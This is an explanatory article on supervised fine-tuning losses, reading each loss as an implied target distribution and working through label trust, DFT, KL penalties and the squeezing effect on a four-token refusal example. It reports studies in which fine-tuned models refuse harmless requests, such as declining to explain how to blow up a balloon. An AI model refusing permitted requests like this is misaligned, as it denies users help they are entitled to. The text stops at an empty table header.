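# Supervised fine-tuning losses as implied target distributions, and how trust in labels shapes what a model learns

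## How a language model is fine-tuned on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from example answers. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict how passages continue in an enormous body of text. Pretraining produces a "base model", which has a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because text that contains one such question often contains more. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, the same model replies that the capital is Paris. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives this example and describes SFT as the simplest way to adapt a language model to a task.

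Developers use SFT to teach models tone, format, mathematics, code and how to refuse dangerous requests, often as preparation for reinforcement learning. What the model learns depends on both the examples and the loss, which is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Most SFT uses one standard loss. Researchers have proposed many others that look unrelated. Some multiply the usual loss by a weight, while others use a second model's predictions. One way to compare them is by the next-token probabilities each loss steers the model toward.

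### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives an English average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Elsewhere in its help pages, OpenAI notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a leading space can be three separate tokens. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *EvenVLM* (2026), a project to fine-tune a vision-language model on the Siberian language Even, started from a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which split Even words into about five tokens each.

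Given some text, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits, written z, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The result is the next-token distribution, p, which gives a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities add up to 1. To write a reply, the software draws a token from p, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

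In a simplified example with only four possible tokens, a model is about to produce the first token of its reply to a user's request. It gives "Here" a probability of 0.60, "You" 0.25, "Sorry" 0.10 and "Please" 0.05. The reply in the training example starts with "Sorry".

| Token | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | Recorded in the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Here | 2.48 | 12 | 0.60 | |
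| You | 1.61 | 5 | 0.25 | |
| Sorry | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 | yes |
| Please | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 | |

The third column adds up to 20, so "Here" has probability 12/20 and "Sorry" has probability 2/20. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change these probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between the logits.

Real vocabularies have far more than four tokens, but the example is fairly realistic. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), a safety study of two language models, lists "Here" among the tokens typical of compliance with unsafe requests and ranks "sorry" first among the refusal tokens for both models. Some models open their refusals differently. *SDialog* (2025) found that Llama-3 8B Instruct assigned the token "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, as in "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The first-token probabilities were more evenly spread on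 harmless requests.

The opening of the example answers also affects what a model learns about refusing. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied where the stock refusal sentence appeared in the safety answers. With the refusal at the start, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set, compared with 60% when the refusal came at the end. In one case, a model trained on answers that open with a refusal apologised and declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Moving the refusal to the end barely changed compliance with harmful requests, which stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 4% on another.

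### What the example answers look like

A demonstration dataset is a collection of prompts with recorded answers. The simplest format in *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a library that trains language models, pairs a prompt such as "The sky is" with a completion such as " blue." For a chat assistant, the software first wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, so the whole conversation becomes one string of tokens.

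At each position in that string, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. An answer of 200 tokens is therefore 200 prediction problems, each with its own next-token distribution and recorded token. The recorded token is called the label, or observed token, and written y. The probability the model currently gives it is p_y. The text before each position is always the recorded text, even where the model would have written something else. When the data comes as prompts and completions, Hugging Face's trainer by default computes the loss only on the completions, so the model is not trained to imitate the prompts.

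These datasets vary greatly in size. According to the RLHF Book, about 10,000 human-written examples was state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out, while around a million prompts is now enough for an excellent starting point, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) used 3.25 million single-turn examples for general fine-tuning alone. They contain 2.79 billion tokens, or roughly 860 per example, and at that scale nobody checks every token by hand.

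The dataset holds exactly one token at each position. It doesn't record which other words the writer might have been just as happy to use, or how sure the writer was, and this missing information matters most for the choice of loss.

### The standard loss and its target

The standard SFT loss at one position is −log p_y, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed token. In the running example p_y is 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. If the dataset had recorded "Here" instead, the loss would have been 0.51. The loss is zero only when p_y is 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum or average of these losses over many positions. Pretraining uses the same formula, but fine-tuning uses different data, leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss, and takes smaller steps. For example, the RLHF Book reports that OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate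 of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

Looked at this way, the loss concerns a single probability. But it has an equivalent form that involves the whole distribution. Cross-entropy compares a target distribution Q with the model's distribution p:

CE(Q, p) = −Σ_k Q_k log p_k

The target Q weights each token's −log p_k by the probability it gives that token. Suppose Q is a one-hot target, which puts probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other token. In the running example, Q gives 1 to "Sorry" and 0 to "Here", "You" and "Please". Three of the four terms vanish, leaving −log 0.10 = 2.30, the standard loss again. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, and Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, both write the standard loss in this form,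 which shows that it treats the observed token as certainly right and every alternative as certainly wrong.

Nothing in the definition of cross-entropy requires a one-hot target. Suppose the target were split evenly, 0.5 on "Here" and 0.5 on "Sorry". The cross-entropy would then be 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.41. Even a model that matched this target perfectly would still have a cross-entropy of 0.69, because the target itself is uncertain. This leftover amount is the target's entropy. Subtracting it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far p is from Q that is zero only when the two are identical:

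KL(Q‖p) = Σ_k Q_k log(Q_k / p_k) = CE(Q, p) − entropy of Q

Here it comes to about 0.71. As long as the target is fixed, its entropy is a constant that training cannot affect, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Some papers state their losses as cross-entropy and others as KL divergence. For a one-hot target, the entropy is zero and the two are equal.

A stop-gradient is an instruction to the training software to use a quantity's current value but treat it as a constant when working out how to change the model. This matters for the many newer losses that contain quantities from the model being trained, because a stop-gradient can reverse what the model learns. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), for example, multiplies −log p_y by p_y itself, which gives 0.10 × 2.30 = 0.23 in the running example. Without a stop-gradient, training could lower this number by making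 "Sorry" less likely, since the product is only 0.15 at p_y = 0.05, and the model would learn to avoid the label. DFT applies a stop-gradient to the weight, which fixes it at 0.10, so training can reduce the loss only by raising p_y, and the weight just makes the update smaller.

### Why a recorded token can be a poor target

A one-hot target makes sense when the recorded token is the one right answer. Often it isn't, and what the model should learn then depends on the reason.

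Sometimes other tokens would have been just as good as the label, so the label is ambiguous. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a worked solution to a problem about interest rates. After "Now,", the pretrained model gives "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of 0.333 each. All three are reasonable, but the dataset has "divide", so the standard loss pushes the other two toward zero. Whole sentences can be ambiguous as well. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the example of describing a red car as being to the left of a gray one. "The gray car is on the right of the red car" is equally correct, but a model fine-tuned on one wording learns that wording.

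Ambiguity of this sort seems to be common. Wang and colleagues examined three models on general, coding and mathematical data and repeatedly found positions where the probability was spread almost evenly over a small number of tokens. An even spread does not mean that the options are equally correct. In one of their examples, the next token is a digit inside a web address, and the model gives nine digits a probability of 0.111 each. Only one digit leads to the right page, but the model cannot predict which.

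A noisy label is a label that is wrong by mistake, such as "negative" attached to a glowing restaurant review. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) traces such mistakes to annotation errors, imperfect preprocessing and automated collection. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked parts of two datasets that researchers rely on, which pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Those items are used to test models, not fine-tune them, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate in SFT data, but it suggests that a dataset's reputation is weak evidence that its labels are correct.

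Wrong labels also do more damage than messy inputs. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, a small Qwen2 model classified restaurant and shop reviews with 94.4% accuracy after clean training. Flipping 40% of the training labels reduced accuracy to 57.7%, while adding typing errors to 40% of the inputs left it at 94.2%. The larger Llama-2 7B fell less under flipped labels, from 94.1% to 85.1%. These models are now old and the errors were artificial, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the two kinds of corruption. According to the RLHF Book, later training stages can repair part of the noise from SFT.

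A misaligned label accurately records unwanted behaviour. For example, the recorded answer to a request for ways to make counterfeit money might open with "Here" and go on to give working instructions. Such an answer can be fluent, correct and consistent with thousands of others in the same dataset, which makes it harder to spot than a random error. Misaligned and noisy labels overlap in their effects, because incorrect answers can also make a model less safe. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that both safety and accuracy dropped sharply when OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data of which as little as 10% was wrong. Xie and colleagues use "misaligned" in another sense, for a label at odds with the pretrained model's predictions. A label can be misaligned in this sense and still be right, even if the model gives it a very low probability.

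A low p_y may mean that the label is bad or that the model has something to learn, as Xie and colleagues also observe. In the running example, the label "Sorry" has a probability of only 0.10. If the user asked about counterfeiting, "Sorry" is what the developers want to teach, and its low probability is the reason to teach it. If the user asked how to blow up a balloon, the label is a mistake, and the model's preference for "Here" is a better guide. If the user asked an assistant without access to email what was in their inbox, "Sorry, I can't see your messages" and "Please paste them here" would both be acceptable. The four probabilities could be the same in all three cases, so p_y alone is not enough to tell them apart.

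In each of these cases, the standard loss pushes the probability of "Sorry" toward 1 and the probabilities of the other three tokens toward 0. Other losses have targets that give the label only part of the probability and spread the rest over other tokens. A loss's target is seldom obvious from its formula, but Xie and colleagues recover it from the loss's gradient g with the rule Q = p − g, where p is the model's current distribution and Q is the target. For any SFT loss, we can then work out which distribution it pushes the model toward when the four probabilities start at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and the label is "Sorry".

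## Working back from a loss to the distribution it teaches

The rule Q = p − g follows from the gradient of cross-entropy. At one position in the text, the gradient g has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry g_j is the rate at which the loss rises as the logit z_j rises. Gradient descent lowers z_j when g_j is positive and raises it when g_j is negative.

### From target to gradient and back

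The derivation starts with how one log-probability depends on one logit. By the softmax formula, log p_k = z_k − log Σ_i exp(z_i). Raising z_j increases the logarithm of the sum at the rate p_j, which lowers log p_k for every token k. If j and k are the same token, it also increases z_k itself, at a rate of 1. Together,

∂ log p_k / ∂z_j = [j = k] − p_j

where [j = k] is 1 for the same token and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy adds up −Q_k log p_k over all tokens, so its gradient is

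g_j = −Σ_k Q_k ([j = k] − p_j) = p_j Σ_k Q_k − Q_j = p_j − Q_j

The last step holds only if Q adds up to 1. The gradient on each logit is then the token's current probability minus its target probability. In the running example, with the tokens in the order "Here", "You", "Sorry", "Please", the gradient of the standard loss is (0.60, 0.25, −0.90, 0.05). Training raises the logit of "Sorry" and lowers the other three.

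Xie and colleagues derive the target implied by any differentiable loss. If p is the model's predicted distribution and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the target is Q = p − g. By construction, cross-entropy toward a fixed Q has the same gradient as the original loss. For the standard loss, Q is the one-hot target, which is (0, 0, 1, 0) when the third of four tokens is the label.

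Many SFT losses depend on the model only through p_y. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of any such loss f(p_y) is the gradient of the standard loss, −log p_y, multiplied by −f′(p_y) × p_y, where f′ is the slope of f. For the loss 1 − p_y this factor is p_y, which is the weight that DFT applies. So DFT and 1 − p_y have the same implied target, even though DFT's formula contains a logarithm and a stop-gradient.

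Without its stop-gradient, DFT would have a factor of p_y(1 + log p_y), which is −0.13 when p_y is 0.10. The factor is negative, and so reverses the update, whenever p_y is below about 0.37.

### Label trust and the residual distribution

Xie and colleagues write the target as a mixture. With t for label trust and r for the residual distribution,

Q = t × one-hot + (1 − t) × r

A hidden yes-or-no variable motivates the target distribution Q. With probability t, the model should imitate the label strictly, and otherwise the target should fall back on a distribution over plausible alternatives. Averaging the two cases gives the mixture Q. Q is linear in t, so if t is itself uncertain, only its average matters.

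The proof that the loss splits in the same way takes one line. Cross-entropy is also linear in its target, so

CE(Q, p) = −Σ_k [t × one-hot_k + (1 − t) × r_k] log p_k = t × CE(one-hot, p) + (1 − t) × CE(r, p)

One term trains the model to imitate the label, and the other trains it to match r. Their gradients add up to t(p − one-hot) + (1 − t)(p − r), which is p − Q again.

Now suppose that a token weight w multiplies the standard loss, with a stop-gradient on w. The gradient becomes w(p − one-hot), and the rule gives

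Q = p − w(p − one-hot) = w × one-hot + (1 − w) × p

The label trust is w and the residual distribution is the model's own current distribution. Xie and colleagues prove this by starting with the mixture. Cross-entropy toward a frozen copy of p has the gradient p − p = 0, so the residual term has no effect on the update and only the weighted label term remains.

In the running example, DFT gives "Sorry" a weight of 0.10. Every token keeps nine-tenths of its current probability, and "Sorry" gains another 0.10, so the target is (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045). The label's target probability is 0.19 rather than 0.10 because it includes the 0.09 that "Sorry" keeps. "Here", "You" and "Please" stay in the ratio 12 : 5 : 1, as in p. Every loss that depends only on p_y preserves the ratios among the other tokens. Such a loss determines how much probability the label should gain, but it contains no information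 about which alternatives are better.

The split into trust and residual is less solid than the target itself. Here are three ways to write (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045):

| Label trust | Residual: Here | You | Sorry | Please |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.225 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.056 |

All three have the same gradient, so no measurement of training could distinguish them. Any target Q can be given a trust of 0 by using Q itself as the residual, and the highest possible trust is the probability Q gives the label. A trust value is therefore meaningful only once the residual is specified. For example, Xie and colleagues assign a trust of 0 to knowledge distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's next-token distribution. This value means only that the supervision comes through the teacher. The teacher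 may well give the label a probability of 0.9, and the model then learns to copy the label most of the time. Trust values can be compared between methods that have the same residual distribution, but otherwise it is safer to compare whole targets.

The equivalence between a loss and its target is also limited to gradients, since the loss values differ. In the running example, DFT's loss is 0.23, while cross-entropy toward (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045) is 1.16. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) rewrites weighted SFT as a reinforcement-learning loss and calls the result a gradient surrogate for the same reason. A falling loss curve for one form therefore can't be read as a curve for the other.

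Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, start from a target and derive a loss. They choose the target that best balances a reward for probability on the label against a penalty for moving away from the current model. This target is the model's distribution with the label's probability multiplied by a factor and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. If the factor is 2.11 in the running example, "Sorry" goes from 0.10 to 0.211, the total becomes 1.111, and dividing by it gives (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045), which is again DFT's target. They prove that a weighted standard loss always reproduces the gradient of such a target. Their method sets the factor by how much the prompt helps a frozen model predict the label, so the factor will usually differ from DFT's, but the target still lies on the same line between p and the one-hot target.

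Both directions need a stop-gradient on the target. When the target is a frozen copy of the model's distribution p, the cross-entropy has zero gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the cross-entropy is the entropy of p, which training could lower by concentrating probability on fewer tokens, whatever the label was.

### Targets that are not probability distributions

So far Q has been a probability distribution, with entries that add up to 1 and are never negative, but the formula Q = p − g doesn't guarantee this.

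Since p sums to 1, Q does too only if the logit gradients sum to 0. Their sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all the logits increase by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the gradients sum to 0 for any loss that depends on the model only through p.

Z-loss, a penalty that developers add to keep training numerically stable, fails this test because its gradient doesn't generally add up to zero. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) writes the penalty as λ(log Z − c)², where Z is the sum of all the exp(z), c is a chosen level and λ sets the strength. Its gradient is 2λ(log Z − c) × p, which adds up to 2λ(log Z − c). In the running example, Z is 20 and log Z is about 3. With c = 0 and λ = 0.05, a strength chosen to make the effect visible, the penalty adds 0.30 × p to the gradient of the standard loss.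 The combined loss has Q = (−0.18, −0.075, 0.97, −0.015), which adds up to only 0.70.

Training toward this Q would remove the effect of the z-loss. The derivation above needed the target to add up to 1, but this Q adds up to 0.70. The gradient of cross-entropy is therefore 0.70 × p − Q, which comes to (0.60, 0.25, −0.90, 0.05), the gradient of the standard loss alone. For a loss like this, we should read the part that depends on p as a target and keep the rest as a separate penalty on the logits.

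Negative entries are more common and interfere less with reading the loss as a target. When a token's weight w is above 1, the formula Q = w × one-hot + (1 − w) × p gives every other token a negative entry. With w = 2, the running example gives (−0.6, −0.25, 1.9, −0.05). This signed target adds up to 1 and has the correct cross-entropy gradient, but no model can match it. iw-SFT weights its training examples by an importance ratio, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran it with weights clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. At 1.8 the target is (−0.48, −0.20, 1.72, −0.04). Xie and colleagues list iw-SFT among the methods that set label trust, but their proof assumes a weight between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover weights above 1.

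A weight of 2 teaches the model the same thing as a weight of 1. The gradient points in the same direction but is twice as long, and it still reaches zero when "Sorry" has a probability of 1. The negative numbers in Q come from writing a large gradient as a difference between two distributions.

With w = 2, the target's negative entries shrink along with the probabilities of their tokens, but in a fixed signed target they stay constant. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021), a study of classifiers trained on noisy labels, uses fixed "extended label distributions" such as 1.2 for dog, −0.1 for cat and −0.1 for deer. The gradient on the cat logit is then the probability of cat plus 0.1, which is positive even when that probability is practically zero, so training never reaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The paper nevertheless argues that such targets can beat ordinary smoothed labels under some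 kinds of label noise. GEM, a loss designed to preserve diversity, also falls outside the plain mixture, and Xie and colleagues treat it as a signed extension.

Unlike a weight of 2, a negative weight pushes the model away from the label. With w = −1, the target in the running example is (1.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1), which isn't a proper distribution. A slightly negative weight can still produce one, because the model gives the label some probability that the target can reduce. The target probability of "Sorry" reaches 0 at a weight of about −0.11. DFT without its stop-gradient has a weight of −0.13 here, which is past that limit. With w = −1, the push away from the label doesn't fade as the label becomes unlikely, and the gradient on its logit is almost 1 when p_y is almost 0.

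### The target of one step and the end of training

DFT's target of (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045) gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.19 for the current update only, because the target depends on p and changes as the model does. If each update moved the model exactly to its target, which is unrealistic, the first would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.10 to 0.19. The second would use a weight of 0.19 and raise it to 0.34, and the next three would raise it to 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97. With a constant weight of 0.10, the probability would rise more slowly, reaching 0.69 after ten updates, but it would also end up near 1.

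Training ends at the stationary point, the model distribution at which the average gradient is zero. For a single prompt whose label is always "Sorry", the standard loss has the same stationary point under any constant positive weight, the one-hot target. DFT shares it, though its gradient also vanishes as p_y approaches 0. A smaller weight slows training but doesn't change where it ends. The weight matters more when many positions compete for the same parameters, because positions with larger weights then affect the result more.

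The two readings come apart more sharply when the loss includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. One common version is

−log p_y + λ KL(reference‖p)

The KL term is cross-entropy toward the reference, apart from a constant, so its gradient is λ(p − reference). The whole gradient is (p − one-hot) + λ(p − reference), and direct inversion gives the target of one step:

Q = one-hot + λ(reference − p)

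Setting the gradient to zero and solving for p gives the stationary point instead:

p = (one-hot + λ × reference) / (1 + λ)

At the start of fine-tuning, the model is usually identical to the reference. The KL term then has no gradient, so the step target is the one-hot target. With λ = 1, the stationary point in the running example is (0.30, 0.125, 0.55, 0.025), where "Here" has half its original probability. The table shows values for the label as training moves toward that point and, hypothetically, beyond it.

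| Current probability of "Sorry" | Its probability in the step target | Its probability at the stationary point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The step target starts far above the stationary point, equals it when the gradient is zero, and drops below it if the model overshoots. This holds for any loss whose Q sums to 1, because g = 0 exactly when Q = p.

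Xie and colleagues use both notions but say little about the switch. Their general rule is direct inversion, but when they classify methods, they describe SFT with this KL penalty by its stationary point, with a label trust of 1/(1 + λ) and the reference model as the residual distribution. The two notions are consistent because the gradient of the loss equals (1 + λ) times the gradient of cross-entropy toward the stationary point. Xie and colleagues move that factor into the learning rate, while direct inversion leaves it in the target. Leaving it there is also why a weight of 2 produced a target with negative entries.

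Dividing out the factor is harmless when it is the same everywhere. It is less clearly harmless for Anchored SFT (ASFT), which adds the same KL penalty to DFT. Xie and colleagues divide by p_y + λ to get a label trust of p_y/(p_y + λ), but p_y + λ differs between tokens and changes during training, as does the resulting target. In the running example with λ = 1, the target gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.18 at the first step. Training stops when p_y² = 0.10, or p_y ≈ 0.32, well below the 0.55 that the standard loss reaches with the same penalty.

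For most purposes, the step target is the right tool for analyzing a single update, and the stationary point is the right tool for analyzing what the model eventually learns. They are the same from the start only if Q does not depend on p, as with the standard loss or a fixed teacher.

### What the target leaves out

A target gives a direction in which to move the logits, but that direction alone does not determine which probabilities increase. The next table shows the result of one step of gradient descent, assuming training could set the four logits directly.

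| | Here | You | Sorry | Please |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Standard loss, step size 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.252 | 0.113 | 0.051 |
| Standard loss, step size 1 | 0.403 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.058 |
| Weight −1, step size 1 | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

The one-hot target gives "Please" a probability of 0, yet its probability rises after both steps with the standard loss. Its logit falls slightly, but the logit of "Here" falls twelve times as far, which frees up probability for the other tokens. For a small step, a token's probability rises whenever its gradient is below the p-weighted average gradient, which is 0.335 here. Over many steps, the probability of "Please" still goes to 0.

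The last row shows a worse version of the same effect. The target for a weight of −1 is (1.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1), so "You" and "Please" both have target values above their current probabilities. Yet both become less likely, and all the probability they and "Sorry" lose goes to "Here", which was already the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in simple softmax models. The effect is worse when the label was already unlikely. They also found it in language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Almost every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the text made up of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. This is one reason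 to be careful about training against unwanted tokens, because the probability they lose goes to whatever the model already favoured.

Training adjusts a model's parameters rather than its logits directly, usually with the Adam optimizer or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny number added to prevent division by zero. A uniform weight of 0.10 on every token therefore changes the implied target from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.54, 0.225, 0.19, 0.045) but barely changes the update. Xie and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. In such experiments, the variation in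 weight from token to token matters, and the overall level matters much less than you would expect from the targets.

Ren and Sutherland deal with the biggest omission, which is that all prompts share the same parameters. They ask how one gradient step on a training prompt changes the model's predictions on some other prompt. To a first approximation, for a step of size η,

change in log p on the other prompt = −η × A × K × G

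G is the gradient on the training prompt's logits, p − Q, and is the only term that depends directly on the target. K measures how much the parameters that move the training prompt's logits also move the other prompt's logits. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and it accounts for the detours in the table above. The model's architecture and current parameters determine K, so two models trained toward the same Q can change quite differently on other prompts.

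Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability the network assigns to "4" when given a picture of a 9, because it processes the two images similarly. The training has little effect on its predictions for digits that look nothing like a 4. To test the idea on language models, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models assigned to various answers to 500 of the training prompts.

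The recorded answers became steadily more likely, as expected from the loss. Rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, first became slightly more likely and then less so. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that training on the recorded answers also raises the probability of similar answers through K, but all answers compete for the same total probability, and this competition outweighs the first effect once that effect weakens. Shuffled versions of the recorded answers became less likely throughout. They are not natural language, so they have little in common with the recorded answers by this measure.

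The most worrying result was that the probability of answers to a different training question also kept rising, although this could not be predicted from the target at any position. Ren and Sutherland suggest that fine-tuning encourages some hallucinations this way, because the model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another. That seems plausible, but they measured the probabilities of chosen texts, not how often the models hallucinated. The models are also small and old by now, and the analysis assumes that the relative influence of prompts on each other stays fairly stable during training. They checked that assumption only in some settings.

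The same mechanism can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. When a model trains on "Sorry" in reply to a request about counterfeiting, the target covers only that request. But if K is large between that prompt and a question about how to blow up a balloon, "Sorry" also becomes a more likely reply to the question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce needless refusals, uses Ren and Sutherland's formula to measure this influence between prompts. It tracks only the first token of the reply because following whole answers would be much more complicated.

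Even within a single answer, the target covers only the positions in the dataset. With DFT, the text before each position is still the recorded text, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* also stresses, so the model isn't learning from its own behaviour even though the residual distribution is its own. If the model generates a reply that opens with "Here", an example beginning with "Sorry" contains no targets for the rest of that reply.

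## How strongly to trust the observed token

Multiplying the standard loss by a weight w sets the trust in the label to w and gives the rest of the target to the model's own predictions. Standard SFT has w = 1 everywhere, so a label with probability p_y = 0.001 under the model counts as fully as one with p_y = 0.999. Most alternatives lower w when p_y is low, on the assumption that an unlikely label is probably a poor one. This works on some tasks and fails badly on others.

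### From full trust to almost none

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare SFT losses within a family that has one adjustable number, α:

f(p_y) = (1 − p_y^α) / α

At α = 1 this is the plain loss 1 − p_y. As α shrinks toward 0, it turns into −log p_y, the standard loss. A loss that depends only on p_y has the token weight −f′(p_y) × p_y. The slope here is −p_y^(α−1), so the weight is p_y^α. The standard loss has a gradient of size 1 − p_y on the label's logit, and multiplying by the weight gives

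size of the gradient on the label's logit = p_y^α × (1 − p_y)

| p_y | α = 0 (standard loss) | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

With the standard loss, a label the model gives probability 0.01 produces a gradient about ten times as large as one it gives 0.90, while with α = 1 the label at 0.90 produces the larger gradient, by a factor of about nine. The gradient is largest when the label's probability p_y equals α/(1 + α), which is 0 for the standard loss, 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.91 for α = 10.

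Any α above 0 gives a confidence-scaled loss, in which a token's weight rises with p_y. DFT is the case α = 1. It weights each token by p_y, which gives it the same gradient as the loss 1 − p_y, so in effect it maximizes the label's probability rather than its log-probability.

Focal loss, from 2017, reflects an older habit in machine learning of concentrating training on the examples a model gets wrong. It does this by multiplying −log p_y by a power of (1 − p_y). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who introduced DFT in *On the Generalization of SFT*, point out that DFT does the reverse. Their reason is that memorising training data is now a bigger problem for large models than failing to fit it.

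### Two derivations of a weight equal to p_y

Wu and colleagues derive DFT from reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. SFT uses recorded answers instead, but its gradient can take the same form. If a is an answer the model writes and P(a) is the probability of that whole answer, then

SFT gradient = −average over the model's answers of [ match(a) / P(a) × gradient of log P(a) ]

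where match(a) is 1 if a is identical to the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. Read this way, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing the recorded answer exactly, distorted by the factor 1/P(a). Wu and colleagues argue that this factor makes gradients excessively large when the recorded answer is unlikely. Multiplying by P(a) removes the factor and gives DFT.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that SFT gradients grow without bound. The model writes the recorded answer with probability P(a), which exactly cancels 1/P(a) and leaves the ordinary gradient. At a single position, the standard loss's gradient on the label's logit is 1 − p_y, which never exceeds 1. DFT changes how much influence tokens have relative to each other. The remaining reward is also an odd goal, because a correct solution in different words gets no reward.

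A bigger gap is that the derivation concerns whole answers. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so its weight is practically zero. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the weight token by token, mainly for numerical stability. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% before fine-tuning and 15.75% after training with the whole-answer weights that follow from the derivation. A gentler version based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities reached 17.21%, and token-level weights reached 31.58%. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why token-level weights work.

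Xie and colleagues reach the same weight by treating label trust as an unknown number with a Beta distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, a for evidence in favour of the label and b for evidence against it, and its mean is a/(a + b). Ideally, the evidence would be a count of how often this token follows this text, but SFT data doesn't provide one. They instead set a = p_y and b = 1 − p_y, so the mean is p_y.

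That conclusion comes from the choice of a and b, not from the Beta distribution itself. Suppose a developer has checked the dataset and counts the result as ten earlier observations, 9.5 in favour of the labels and 0.5 against. For "Sorry" in the running example, a is then 9.5 + 0.10 and b is 0.5 + 0.90, so the trust is 9.6/11, or 0.87, rather than 0.10.

The probability p_y also differs from trust in that it estimates how often a token comes next, not whether to copy it. For the digit in a web address, this argument would give a trust of just 0.11, even though only the recorded digit was correct. Xie and colleagues call p_y a proxy, and experiments would have to show whether it is a good one.

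### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues tested p_y on tasks for which pretraining had prepared the models to very different degrees. They fine-tuned base models on 67,000 worked maths solutions, 23,000 medical reasoning problems, or 40,000 synthetic "figfont" puzzles, which draw letters with keyboard characters. They measured preparation by the mean p_y over the training labels before fine-tuning. It was 0.76 to 0.81 in mathematics and 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine. On the puzzles it was 0.01 for three models and 0.07 for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B.

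| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | Standard loss, only where p_y ≥ 0.2 | Weight p_y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
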